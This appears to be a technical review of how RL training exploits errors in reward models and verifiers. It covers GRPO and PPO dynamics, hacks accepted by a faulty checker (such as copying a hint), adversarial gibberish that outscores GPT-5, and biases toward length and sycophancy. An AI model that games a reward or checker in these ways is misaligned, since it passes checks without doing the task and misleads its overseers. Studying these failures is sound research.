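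Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, count how many outputs a training run must score. In their model, each prompt has one correct response, which earns a reward of 1, and all others earn 0. The number of scored outputs needed grows in proportion to 1/α, where α is the initial likelihood of the correct response. If the base policy is no more likely to produce that response than a random string of tokens, this number can grow exponentially with the response's length.

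They also study a reward that checks the response after every token. With this reward, the number of scored outputs needed for training grows only linearly with length, times a factor that depends on how likely the base policy is to choose each correct token. The same analysis would apply to a faulty checker that rewarded one wrong response for each prompt, provided those responses met the model's mathematical conditions. An error can therefore be far easier to learn when scores rise along the way to it than when it is isolated, even if the final responses are equally improbable.

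### Common, mediocre outputs attract the policy first

A rare output with a positive advantage can also become less likely if the logits of other outputs rise faster. Shang and colleagues show an extreme case in their Theorem 1, with one best output, one mediocre output, and a set of bad ones, all with unrelated features. If the best output starts out rare enough, the policy first concentrates on the mediocre output, and the probability of the best one falls. Once the policy produces the mediocre output almost every time, nearly all of its outputs earn the same reward, so hardly any gradient remains and the policy can stay there for an arbitrarily long time.

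One simulation has five outputs. The best has a reward of 1, the mediocre one 0.8, and the other three −1. In one run, the best output starts with a probability of 5%, the mediocre one with 50%, and the bad ones with 15% each. The average reward is zero, so the initial gradient on each output's logit is its probability times its reward. This is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 for the best output and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for the mediocre one. The mediocre output's logit therefore rises eight times as fast, and the best output immediately begins to lose probability. If the best output starts at 15% instead, the ratio is 2.5 and the policy takes less time to favor the best output.

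Shang and colleagues then changed the mediocre output's reward to −1, and the policy moved directly to the best output. In this case, a large error in the reward improved training. The results were similar with sampled gradients.

The theorem compares the same two rewards. The time to reach near-optimal reward grows at least as fast as p^(−14/13) with the accurate reward and no faster than 1/p with the erroneous one, where p is the initial probability of the best output. The gap in time can be arbitrarily large, but the guaranteed ratio grows slowly, increasing tenfold only when p falls by a factor of 10¹³. The theorem also requires the mediocre output to start with a probability of at least 80%, but the simulation shows a clear delay at 50%, so the effect can occur outside the conditions of the proof.

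*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) gives an example with three actions, whose rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and whose starting probabilities are 1%, 5% and 94%. The second-best action gets more than four times the initial push of the best one, and ordinary policy gradient needs over 7,000 iterations to escape. The paper's alternative algorithm reduces the influence of actions that are both rare and worse than average, because these actions lower the average reward and so make the mediocre action look good. It escapes much faster, although Mei and Osband also construct a case with shared parameters in which it gets stuck.

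These results apply to isolated outliers because training responds only to the proxy reward. The "best" output in the theorem could be a worthless one with the highest proxy reward, and the "mediocre" output could be a common answer that the reward model slightly overrates. The policy would then move toward the overrated answer first and might not reach the outlier within any practical amount of training. Shang and colleagues similarly argue that a middling proxy reward can keep the policy near common, low-quality outputs even if a better output has a higher proxy reward.

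Shared features can either remove the delay or make it worse. In another set of simulations, Shang and colleagues kept the initial probabilities at 5% and 50% but varied the overlap between the best and mediocre outputs' features. With a positive overlap, the best output gets an initial push of about 0.11 from itself and 0.42 from the mediocre output, and the policy learns it without stalling. With a negative overlap of the same size, the mediocre output contributes −0.42 instead, and the policy stalls for longer than it would with unrelated features. They prove that for some starting points with a negative overlap, the policy never reaches the best output. An outlier could benefit from a positive overlap in the same way if the model represented it similarly to common, well-rewarded answers.

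The attraction to mediocre outputs also appears in language models. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts that all included the same two extra instructions, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, while the other gave a full point only if the model followed both. When one instruction was much easier for the model at the start, the half-points could lead it to learn only that one. With the all-or-nothing reward, the model sometimes learned both, but this depended on it producing enough fully correct answers by chance. In about half of the runs, it learned neither. Initial probability did not fully explain the results, since the model learned some other pairs of instructions from half-points despite a large initial difference between them.

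### A test with 13 reward models

If rare outputs have little effect on training, a reward model's mistakes on them should matter less than its mistakes on common ones. To test this, Shang and colleagues used RLOO to train four language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on each of 13 reward models, with a separate reward model standing in for the true reward. They then checked how well several measures of reward-model accuracy predicted the gains in true reward.

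The standard measure of a reward model is how often it ranks the better of two answers higher. One alternative ignores a wrong ranking if the worse answer still scores below the policy's average, because such an answer has a negative advantage, so training lowers its probability. This measure usually predicted gains in true reward better than the standard one. Another gave more weight to pairs of answers that were likely under the policy. Contrary to what the theory suggests, this did not consistently improve the predictions. The correlations with the gains stayed below 0.4 for all the measures, and some were negative.

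Shang and colleagues conclude that mistakes on improbable answers are not the main reason standard accuracy predicts so poorly, at least for these models and data. But this is only weak evidence against the probability-times-advantage rule, because their weights used an average probability per token, to avoid penalizing long answers, instead of each answer's actual probability. Suppose two 100-token answers have average log-probabilities of −1 and −2 per token. The first is about 10⁴³ times as likely as the second, but the probability used in its weight is only 2.7 times as large. All the measures also depend only on which answer scored higher, so an absurdly high score on a bad answer counts as the same mistake as a slightly high one.

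## How sampling, reward normalization and shared features alter that pull

The probability-times-advantage rule assumes an exact gradient. Real training estimates the gradient from a batch of samples, and most algorithms also rescale the rewards or limit the size of each update. These differences can give a rare output more or less influence than the rule implies.

### Rare outputs arrive in jolts

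An output directly affects an update only if the policy samples it. If its probability is one in a billion and each batch contains 1,024 samples, it appears in about one batch in a million. In that batch, it makes up 1/1,024 of the samples, about a million times its probability under the policy. Without any rescaling, its average effect over many batches is the same as under the exact gradient, but nearly all batches contribute nothing to that average.

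The effect of drawing a rare output once depends on its score. Suppose the policy is tabular, ordinary outputs score 0, and the learning rate is 0.1. If the rare output scores 3, one draw raises its logit by only 0.0003. If it scores a million, one draw raises its logit by about 98, when 21 would be enough to make it as likely as all other outputs combined. With exact gradients, the policy would gradually shift to this million-point output over about 10,000 steps. With sampling, there is only a 1% chance that the policy draws it at all in that time.

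Gradient clipping limits such jumps by shortening the batch's gradient if it exceeds a set length. But the outlier still determines most of the update's direction, so the policy learns little from the rest of the batch.

In *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (2021), Garg, Zhanson and colleagues looked for dominant samples by training policies with PPO on eight simulated robot-control tasks. They measured the kurtosis of the gradients, a statistic that a few extreme values can inflate. The gradients became more heavy-tailed as training went on. In the first update on each new batch, dividing each sample's gradient by its advantage removed the heavy tail, so it had come from extreme advantages. In later updates on the same batch, the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities made the tail even heavier.

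PPO clips this ratio, which offset the second effect but left the extreme advantages unchanged. When Garg and colleagues also capped the advantages, with a threshold tuned for each task, performance improved on five of the eight tasks. However, the extreme advantages were mostly negative, probably because the network that predicts rewards had overestimated some actions. The study shows that a few samples can dominate PPO's updates, but it is not evidence that policies find outputs with absurdly high scores.

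Ratio clipping also affects how far one batch can raise the probability of a rare output. An output with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once the ratio of its new probability to its old one passes a limit, often 1.2. This limit is weak for text because PPO usually applies it to each token separately. If each of 100 tokens becomes 20% more likely, the whole output becomes about 80 million times as likely. GSPO, a variant of GRPO, applies the limit to the geometric mean of the token ratios instead. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) used an upper limit of 1.0004 in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*. A 100-token output reaches that limit when it becomes only 4% more likely. Neither limit affects the first update on a batch, when every ratio is exactly 1.

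### Normalization removes an outlier's height

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose it samples G answers to a prompt, of which G − 1 get the same score and one scores higher by h. The average is then h/G above the common score. The outlier lies h(G − 1)/G above the average, and each of the others lies h/G below it. The standard deviation works out at h√(G − 1)/G, so h cancels in the division:

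outlier's advantage = √(G − 1), and every other advantage = −1/√(G − 1).

For G = 16, these are about 3.9 and −0.26, whether the outlier is ahead by 0.01 points or a million. (Some implementations use the sample standard deviation, which divides by G − 1 instead of G and gives the outlier 3.75.) Li and colleagues prove that √(G − 1) is the highest advantage any answer can get, whatever the other scores in the group.

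*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same value for a single correct answer when a checker gives only 0 or 1. GRPO therefore treats a vastly overrated output the same as the only correct solution to a hard problem. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that with 0/1 rewards, the size of a prompt's update is proportional to √(k(G − k))/G, where k of the G answers are correct. One success in 16 gives 0.24, about half the value for an even split, so such a group does not produce an especially large update.

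Because of this bound, a high score can no longer make up for rarity. In the earlier power-law example, with P(X > t) = t⁻³, errors above 1,000 had a combined push of 1.5 millionths under the exact gradient. With GRPO and groups of 16, their combined push is at most about 4 billionths, which is their probability times 3.9. The difference is much greater for the heavier tail t⁻¹·¹, where the push falls from 5.5 to at most 0.002.

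In RLOO, an outlier's advantage grows in proportion to its lead over the other answers, because the formula, given in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025), does not divide by the standard deviation. An outlier that beats 15 equal answers by 1,000 points gets an advantage of 1,000, and each of the others gets about −67. RLOO's gradient estimate is unbiased because it compares each answer only with the others, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains. The results for exact gradients therefore still describe the average update. An outlier's advantage also grows with its lead in Dr. GRPO, which omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

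Under GRPO, an outlier can still weaken what the policy learns from the other answers in its group. Li and colleagues took a reward model's saved scores for 5,000 groups of 16 answers and shifted one score in each group by 16 times the standard deviation of all the scores. The differences between the other answers' advantages shrank to a median of 3.6% of their original size. The policy would learn almost nothing from such a group about which of the 15 ordinary answers was better. This effect stays within one group under GRPO. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) describes an optional step in PPO that rescales the rewards of a whole minibatch by their standard deviation, so an outlier there would also shrink the differences between answers to other prompts.

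Normalization has the opposite effect on weak biases, which it amplifies. Suppose 16 answers are equally good, but the reward model adds a thousandth of a point for each extra sentence. RLOO gives them advantages of a few thousandths. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is just as small, so the longest answers get advantages well above 1, as if they were much better than the rest. A weak length bias can therefore determine the update when the answers are otherwise tied.

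*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a similar problem in a recommendation system whose reward depended on how many people had named an item. If only one list in a group contained a named item, that list got the same advantage whether one person out of 40 had named the item or all 40 had. In one run with this reward, the KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. Another model trained normally after the researchers added a control on length, so the amplification does not always cause a failure.

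PPO implementations can also clip the reward. The version in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) subtracts the average reward, divides by the standard deviation, and clips the result at −δ and δ. With δ = 0.3, one of the settings tested, an isolated outlier that scores 1,000 standard deviations above average gets the same reward as an ordinary answer that scores 0.3 above. If the scores follow a normal distribution, 38% of outputs get this maximum reward.

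Clipping of this kind does much less against a smooth bias. Answers slightly longer than average still get slightly more reward, and the average rises as the policy's answers get longer, so further length is always rewarded. This may be why training with δ = 0.3 looked stable at first but showed the same upward trends as the runs that eventually collapsed into repetitive, high-scoring patterns. A fixed ceiling on the reward, by contrast, removes the incentive once scores reach it. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), lowering such a ceiling in PPO reduced reward hacking, much as raising the weight of the KL penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 did.

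### Random behaviour blurs narrow errors

When actions are numbers, such as the forces in a robot's joints, a common kind of policy chooses a central action and adds Gaussian noise. Training then improves the reward averaged over that noise. *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2024) shows that this average follows the heat equation, with the variance of the noise in place of time. A narrow spike in the reward flattens out like a hot spot on a metal plate.

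The loss is easy to calculate for a reward bump that is itself Gaussian, with height h and width w. If the noise has standard deviation σ in each of d dimensions, a policy centred exactly on the bump gains on average

h · (w²/(w² + σ²))^(d/2).

If a bump of height h is a tenth as wide as the noise, the policy gains about a tenth of h in one dimension, but only about 10⁻¹⁰ of h in ten dimensions. A bump three times as wide as the noise keeps 59% of its height in ten dimensions. Averaging over the noise therefore removes almost all of a narrow error's effect, unless the error is extraordinarily high, but leaves much of a broad error's effect.

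In the cases Wang and colleagues studied, the narrow feature was a good solution. The best policies for controlling a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) lie on a narrow spike, and policy-gradient training struggles because the noise averages the spike away. But training can fail with too little noise, because the reward surface stays too jagged for gradients to be useful. Wang and colleagues also prove that a policy with any noise cannot be at a strict local maximum. Training that converges to such a maximum must therefore reduce the noise to zero. As the noise shrinks, narrower features of the reward start to affect training, but only those close to the current policy.

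Text has no comparable notion of distance. Changing one word in an answer can make it a million times less likely, while a complete paraphrase may be as likely as the original. The policy's samples are therefore spread over probable outputs that may look nothing alike. A language model can also learn to repeat one exact string almost every time, whereas a robot policy with fixed noise would rarely hit a narrow bump in the reward even if its actions were centered on it. Averaging over the policy's outputs makes an isolated outlier hard to find in text, but the policy can exploit the outlier fully once it has found it.

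### When correct answers pull errors along

In a neural network, which outputs count as nearby depends on the features they share. Shang and colleagues' equation gives the push that each output receives from the others. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) applies the same idea to groups of outputs. In its setting, an automatic checker gives 1 to every correct response and also to some wrong ones, which the paper calls *hacks*. Correct responses and hacks earn the same reward, so reward size cannot explain why one group grows faster than the other.

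Let C, H and R stand for correct responses, hacks and rejected responses. Let p be the probability that the checker accepts a response, and q the share of hacks among the accepted ones. For each group, let s be the gradient of the logarithm of its total probability, which is the direction in parameter space that makes the group more likely. The log-odds of a hack against a correct response, log(P(H)/P(C)), then change at the rate

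p(1 − p) · [(s_H − s_C) · (s_C − s_R) + q‖s_H − s_C‖²].

The gradient of the average reward is p(1 − p)[(1 − q)s_C + q·s_H − s_R], so it points away from rejected responses and towards the current mixture of accepted ones. Taking its inner product with s_H − s_C, the direction that favors hacks over correct responses, gives the equation.

Moya and colleagues call the term with q *hack bias*. Hacks contribute to the gradient in proportion to their share of the accepted responses, so this term is never negative and grows as hacks become more common. The other term is *correctness-to-hack leakage*. It is positive if the change that makes correct responses more likely than rejected ones also favors hacks over correct responses. Suppose rejected answers average 150 words, correct ones 200 and hacks 400. A policy that learns to write longer answers will move towards the correct ones, but even more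 towards the hacks. If the rejected answers average 350 words instead, the policy learns to write shorter answers, which moves it away from the hacks.

Moya and colleagues tested this in a small decision problem with eight prompts. For each prompt, the policy chose among 16 correct responses, 16 hacks and 16 rejected responses. At the start of every run, the checker accepted two thirds of the policy's choices, and 30% of the accepted choices were hacks. Only the features of the rejected responses differed between conditions. The table shows the feature that varied as answer lengths, on the same invented scale as above.

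| Average length of rejected answers | Leakage at the start | Hack bias at the start | What happened to correctness as acceptance rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 words | +1 | 1.2 | Rose briefly, then fell |
| 250 words | −1 | 1.2 | Rose, then fell later |
| 350 words | −3 | 1.2 | Kept rising |

So the same reward errors, equally common at the start, led to early hacking, late hacking or no hacking. The outcome also depended on the initial share of hacks. With leakage at −1, the equation predicts that this share will grow if it starts above 25%. In the experiments, correctness kept rising when the share started at 10%, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell from the start at 50%.

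If the policy had only three responses, one of each kind, with a separate logit for each, hacks would gain on correct responses only if hacks were already more common. In the runs that started with a 30% share, hacks made up 20% of all responses and correct ones 47%, yet hacking still prevailed in two of the three conditions. Shared features can therefore overturn the advantage that more common outputs would otherwise have.

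The experiments used exact gradients, but Moya and colleagues found a similar outcome when they trained a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, with GRPO. The task was to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, and the checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that had the right final pair but was wrong elsewhere. Earlier training on examples had left the model producing a mixture of correct, hacked (accepted but wrong) and rejected answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of its answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The hacked answer differed for each prompt, but copying the hint worked for all of them, so what the model learned on one prompt carried over to the others. When the researchers also used correctness labels for a quarter of the accepted answers to steer training away from hacks, 95.2% of the model's answers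 were correct.

Hacks were common from the start in all these runs. If a hack instead has a probability of one in a billion, q and the hack bias are both almost zero, so whether the hack initially gains on correct responses depends on leakage. If the hack's features are unrelated to those of any other output, leakage is negative and the hack falls behind. If the hack exaggerates a trait that already distinguishes accepted from rejected answers, leakage can be positive, and the hack can gain on correct responses before the policy has ever produced it.

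### How a smooth bias can lead to extreme outputs

Suppose, in an invented example, that the lengths of the base policy's answers are normally distributed with a mean of 200 words and a standard deviation of 50. An answer of 600 words or more then has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, so no training run would draw one at the start. But suppose also that the reward rises by 0.2 points for every 50 words, and that a single parameter controls length. The exact gradient then raises the mean by 10 words per unit of time, so it reaches 600 words after 40 units, or 400 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. At every stage, about one sample in six is at least 50 words longer than the current mean.

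If the reward model also gave a score of 1,000 to any answer of more than 600 words, that error would be an isolated outlier for the base policy, and training would probably never encounter it without the length bias. A policy trained with the length bias would start producing such answers regularly well before its average length reached 600 words. A smooth bias can therefore lead the policy to an isolated outlier, so both can help explain the same training failure.

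*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* reports a pattern that fits the start of this process. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Chinese-language model with a basic version of PPO. In the test pairs where their reward model differed most from human judges, it had preferred notably longer answers, some of which contained made-up facts. During training, the policy's answers also became longer, and the distribution of their rewards shifted away from the original and developed a long tail. The collapsed policy's answers lay outside the range that the reward model had learned to judge, and neither people nor GPT-4 rated the policy's behaviour as better, despite the higher rewards.

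The researchers did not test whether length caused the long tail, and did not identify any isolated fault that the policy had reached. But the tail appeared during training, so measuring only the base policy's outputs would have missed it.

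## What measurements of reward models find: tails, adversarial inputs and biases

Researchers can examine a reward model without training a policy on it. They choose texts, score them with the model and look for scores that make no sense. The errors they find depend largely on the texts they choose. Samples from a language model reveal errors that a policy would encounter often, while deliberate searches can reach texts that no sample would include.

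### Tails of sampled scores

Kwa and colleagues measured two openly available reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a small one built on Pythia 1.4B. Both scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens drawn uniformly at random. Starling also scored 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens, each begun with five random tokens and continued by the chat model Llama 2 7B.

To judge the tails, Kwa and colleagues plotted the scores against normal and exponential distributions. They also used the Hill estimator, which divides each of the k highest scores by the (k+1)th highest and averages the logarithms of these ratios. For a power law with P(X > t) = t⁻ᵃ, this average settles near 1/a.

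The small model's scores for random tokens looked roughly normal. So did Starling's scores for Llama's text, and the Hill estimate for those scores never settled. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, and the Hill estimate stayed near 0.20 over part of its range, as it would for a power law with an exponent of 5. Kwa and colleagues gave more weight to the result for Llama's text because a chat model is a more reasonable base policy than one that outputs random tokens.

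This is decent evidence of light tails for one chat model, but the texts were short and did not answer real requests. The measurements also cover the proxy reward rather than its error, and Kwa and colleagues consider it possible, though unusual, for the error to be heavy-tailed when the proxy reward is light-tailed. The Hill estimator has a further weakness here, because it uses ratios of scores and a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. For example, scores of 2.2 and 1.2 have a log ratio of 0.61, but adding 10 to every score lowers it to 0.09 without changing any of the reward model's predictions.

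Estimates of tail shape can also be unreliable when the sample is small. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) estimated the tail index of the toxicity scores that a classifier gave to text from four language models. This index is positive for a power law, zero for an exponential or normal tail, and negative for a distribution with an upper limit. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts per condition, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise the index from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was only 0.009.

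The high indices were an artefact of the classifier's outputs, which are probabilities and pile up just below 1. When Zhou converted the probabilities to log-odds and examined the top 1% of scores, the indices of all four models fell to between −0.18 and 0. Kwa and colleagues avoided this problem by using raw rewards, which have no ceiling, and Zhou considers their conclusion consistent with the corrected results.

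Detecting a difference of 0.1 between two tail indices takes about 31,000 samples from each source, according to Zhou's formula, if the top 5% count as the tail. Comparing a single sample with a fixed value takes half as many, so 16,000 answers would be just enough to tell an index of 0.1 from zero. But an index of zero would not prove that a tail is light in the sense the theorems require, because lognormal distributions are heavy-tailed and also have an index of zero.

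In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) measured tails separately for each of 500 prompts, using 1,024 answers per prompt. They use "heavy-tailed" in a different sense, because they first rescale rewards to lie between 0 and 1. They model the share of answers with rewards within u of the maximum as u^(1/κ), and call the tail heavy if κ is large. With κ at 0.5, one answer in 10,000 comes within 0.01 of the maximum, and with κ at 2, one in ten does. The estimates varied widely from prompt to prompt, so a pooled sample may hide prompts with unusual tails. The error analysis in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) instead assumes a normal upper tail.

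Hsu and colleagues also used best-of-n with up to 1,024 answers on mathematics and multiple-choice questions with checkable answers. As n grew, accuracy typically rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. The reward models must therefore have overrated some wrong answers that ordinary language models give fairly often, perhaps once in a few hundred attempts. Because the rewards were bounded, this overoptimization did not require a heavy tail in the theorems' sense.

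### The price of one searched input

The automated search mentioned earlier changed the tokens of 133-token inputs over 1,000 rounds to raise the scores Starling gave them. The best input scored 2.24. Kwa and colleagues asked how much a policy would gain by producing that input 1% of the time and otherwise behaving like the base policy, Llama 2.

If α is the share of outputs that consist of the searched input and q is its base probability, the KL divergence is approximately

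α · log(α/q) = 0.01 × (1,339.70 − 4.61) ≈ 13.35 nats.

The gain in average reward is α times the gap between the input's score and the base policy's average, or 0.01 × 2.57 ≈ 0.026. (The printed formula gives the base average as 0.33, but the stated gain is correct only if the average is −0.33. With 0.33, the gain would be 0.019.)

Each extra point of reward gained in this way adds about 520 nats of KL divergence, so the exploit would lower the KL-penalized objective unless β were below about 0.002. With the same 13.35 nats, the policy could instead sample only from the highest-scoring one in 630,000 of the base policy's outputs. If the scores are roughly normal, these lie more than 4.6 standard deviations above the average. By contrast, in the earlier power-law example, which has a heavy tail, a divergence of only 0.013 nats raised the average error by 1.5 points.

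The calculation shows that this input is not worth exploiting, but a better search might find a better one. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out a reward heavy-tailed enough to cause catastrophic Goodhart in some situations.

### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

Later searches found much larger errors. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes successful attacks on three reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. The researchers trained a language model to write answers that the target model scored highly and other reward models did not. Each target had its own weaknesses; the 70-billion-parameter model, for instance, could reward nonsense in the middle of a long text. In a separate test, two methods that only slightly alter an existing answer rarely found a badly overrated variant, even with 50 attempts per prompt.

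Those answers still had to resemble natural language. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) dropped that requirement and searched for nonsense that a reward model would score highly, using only the model's scores as feedback. They attacked two 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward models, one built on Llama and the other on Qwen. The Llama-based model had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of how well reward models pick the better answer. The table shows average scores on 100 test prompts, with eight outputs per prompt for everything except GPT-5. The percentages are the share of gibberish outputs that scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

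| Text scored | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | −3.4 | −7.9 |
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | 8.1 |
| Gibberish, first version of the search | 33.6 (98%) | 16.9 (98%) |
| Gibberish, second version of the search | 43.8 (100%) | 14.8 (93%) |

The winning outputs mix repeated fragments of code, punctuation and words from several languages, and none of the published examples answers its prompt. In the most extreme case, gibberish scores 26 points higher than GPT-5's answer. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap corresponds to predicted odds of more than 200 billion to one that a person would prefer the gibberish.

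A sample of random strings can be misleading about how high gibberish can score. For the Llama-based model, the highest and lowest scores among eight random strings for the same prompt differed by only 1.8 points on average, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.6. If the scores were normally distributed, the highest-scoring gibberish would lie more than 70 standard deviations above the mean. Scoring 30,000 random strings, as Kwa and colleagues did with their models, would almost certainly have given no hint that gibberish could score this high.

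In one version of the search, high scores also depended on length. When Zhang and colleagues truncated the outputs, the average score stayed below GPT-5's at every length up to 1,792 tokens, then jumped from about 7 to more than 30 between 1,792 and 2,048 tokens. If a policy gradually lengthened such a text, the rewards at shorter lengths would give little sign of the jump. A search over 133-token inputs, like the one on Starling, could also miss errors of this kind, although Starling may not have had them.

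Zhang and colleagues don't report how probable the gibberish is under an ordinary policy, but the input Kwa and colleagues found by search allows a rough estimate. Its negative log-probability averaged about 10 nats per token. At that rate, a 2,048-token text would have a probability of about one in 10^9,000. The true probability is probably higher, because repetition makes later tokens easier to predict. Even if only 100 tokens were that improbable and the rest were certain, the probability would be about one in 10^437.

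By these measures, the gibberish consists of isolated outliers for an ordinary language model, but not for the model trained to find it. Zhang and colleagues searched with GRPO, without a KL penalty, and set up the experiment so that the reward model received nonsense from the first step. In one version, the initial outputs scored −18 on average, but about 1% of them scored higher than GPT-5's answers. Training raised the average above GPT-5's, to 43.8. The nonsense outputs covered enough intermediate scores for a policy gradient to follow.

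### Five biases in five reward models

Measuring biases on ordinary text requires a different method, in which researchers compare answers that differ in one trait. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) did this in *One Bias After Another* for four recent reward models, including both Skywork models that Zhang and colleagues attacked, and an older one built on DeBERTa.

To test for length bias, Fein and colleagues paired correct and incorrect answers to school mathematics questions. The correct answer was either concise, at about 170 words, or rewritten to about 480 words. For overconfidence, they tested whether a correct answer still beat an incorrect one when the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". For sycophancy, they added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that the reward model otherwise got right, and counted how often it then scored the user's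 answer above the correct one.

| Reward model | Prefers the correct answer when it is concise / long | Loss of accuracy when the correct answer is hedged | Sides with a mistaken user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75% / 68% | 27 points | 31% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 85% / 71% | 23 points | 24% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79% / 68% | 31 points | 43% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81% / 56% | 23 points | 58% |
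| DeBERTa (older) | 50% / 84% | 9 points | 63% |

The older model had the familiar bias toward long answers. It did well only when the correct answer was the long one, and was at chance when the correct answer was concise. The recent models were biased toward short answers. Fein and colleagues attribute this to developers curating the training data to remove the length bias, which seems to have overcorrected it.

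Whether a reward model favours longer or shorter answers also depends on the task. On open-ended prompts from the AlpacaEval benchmark, Fein and colleagues compared 64 answers to the same prompt and found that all three Skywork models scored longer answers slightly higher, with correlations between 0.07 and 0.13. A policy trained on one of these reward models might therefore learn to give longer answers to some prompts and shorter ones to others. These correlations do not prove error, since longer answers may sometimes be better.

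The bias against hedging is more clearly a fault, because it persists when the answer is wrong. On one set of mathematics questions, the four recent models preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer to the unhedged version in less than 6% of cases.

Answer order also affected accuracy. When the correct option moved between positions A and D in a multiple-choice list, the recent models' accuracy had a standard deviation across positions of 8 to 17 points on mathematics questions, but only 1 to 5 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In a plain list of options, the recent models generally favoured the first option over the last.

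The fifth bias concerns the style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues scored 4,800 answers and measured how much more probable each answer was under one language model than under nine others. This measure's correlation with reward had an average strength of only about 0.1, but all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The reward models may give higher scores to familiar phrasing, but Qwen-like answers may also have been better on average. The correlation cannot distinguish between these explanations.

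### Which biases are close to linear?

Fein and colleagues also tested how simply the reward models represent these traits. They trained a linear classifier to recognize a trait from the final layer's activations, the internal numbers from which the model computes its score. They then deleted the direction the classifier had used and trained another. If the model represents the trait along a single direction, the second classifier should do no better than chance. They scored the classifiers by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

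| Trait | First classifier | After deleting one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Hedging | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Answer order | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Model style | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |
| Sycophancy | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |

Fein and colleagues conclude that length, hedging and answer order are close to linear, while style and sycophancy are more complex. Their results fit this well for hedging and answer order, and also for length except in the smallest Skywork model, where the second classifier still reached 0.77. The evidence that style differs is weaker, because its figures resemble those for answer order.

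In the narrower sycophancy test, the classifier had to separate agreement with a wrong user from agreement with a right one, and it mostly did poorly. This suggests that the reward models represent both kinds of agreement similarly. Agreement itself could still be a simple trait. If so, the difficulty is that agreement is often warranted. Consistent with this, deleting an agreement direction tended to reduce helpful agreement as well.

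A bias that is hard to describe linearly inside the reward model can still affect training broadly. Ordinary policies often agree with the user, for example, so a reward for agreement would influence many updates. Conversely, finding a linear direction for a trait does not prove that the reward rises steadily with it. Most of these tests compared only two versions of an answer, such as hedged and unhedged, and did not measure how the reward changes as the trait grows stronger.

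### One reward model, two kinds of error

Skywork-Llama-8B overrates confident answers and scores some gibberish 26 points higher than GPT-5's answers. It has both errors despite its high benchmark rank. Which error a policy will exploit also depends on where training starts and how it searches.

If a policy that writes ordinary answers trains on this reward model with batches of 1,024 samples, a single batch would usually be enough to detect the correlation between length and reward. On prompts like those from AlpacaEval, that correlation is 0.13, and the sampling error in one batch is about 0.03. By the estimates above, the policy would never sample the gibberish unless training first changed its outputs enormously.

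If the policy's ordinary answers score as well as GPT-5's, even a gibberish text with a probability of one in 10^437 would begin to dominate the exact optimal policy once the KL penalty coefficient β fell below about 0.026. For a text with a probability of one in 10^9,000, the threshold would be about 0.0013. A policy trained with no KL penalty could therefore avoid such texts only because its updates never led it to them.

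## What policies learn when trained on learned reward models

A reward model can contain many errors that no policy ever exploits. Training a policy on the reward model and examining how its outputs change is the direct way to find the errors that do get exploited. In most of the published experiments below, the policy drifts towards longer or more elaborate text, though a few runs have ended in text that no person would write.

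### A true reward that rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues designed the experiment that many later studies copy. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, as a stand-in for the true reward. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of those pairs. They optimized a policy against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty.

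With both methods, the true reward rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the policy's KL divergence from the base policy, the fitted curves for the gain in true reward are

best-of-n: d · (α − β · d)

PPO: d · (α − β · log d).

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly it erodes (this is not the β that weights the KL penalty). Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. On these curves, best-of-n loses its whole gain once the KL divergence reaches four times its value at peak gain, and PPO does so at 7.4 times.

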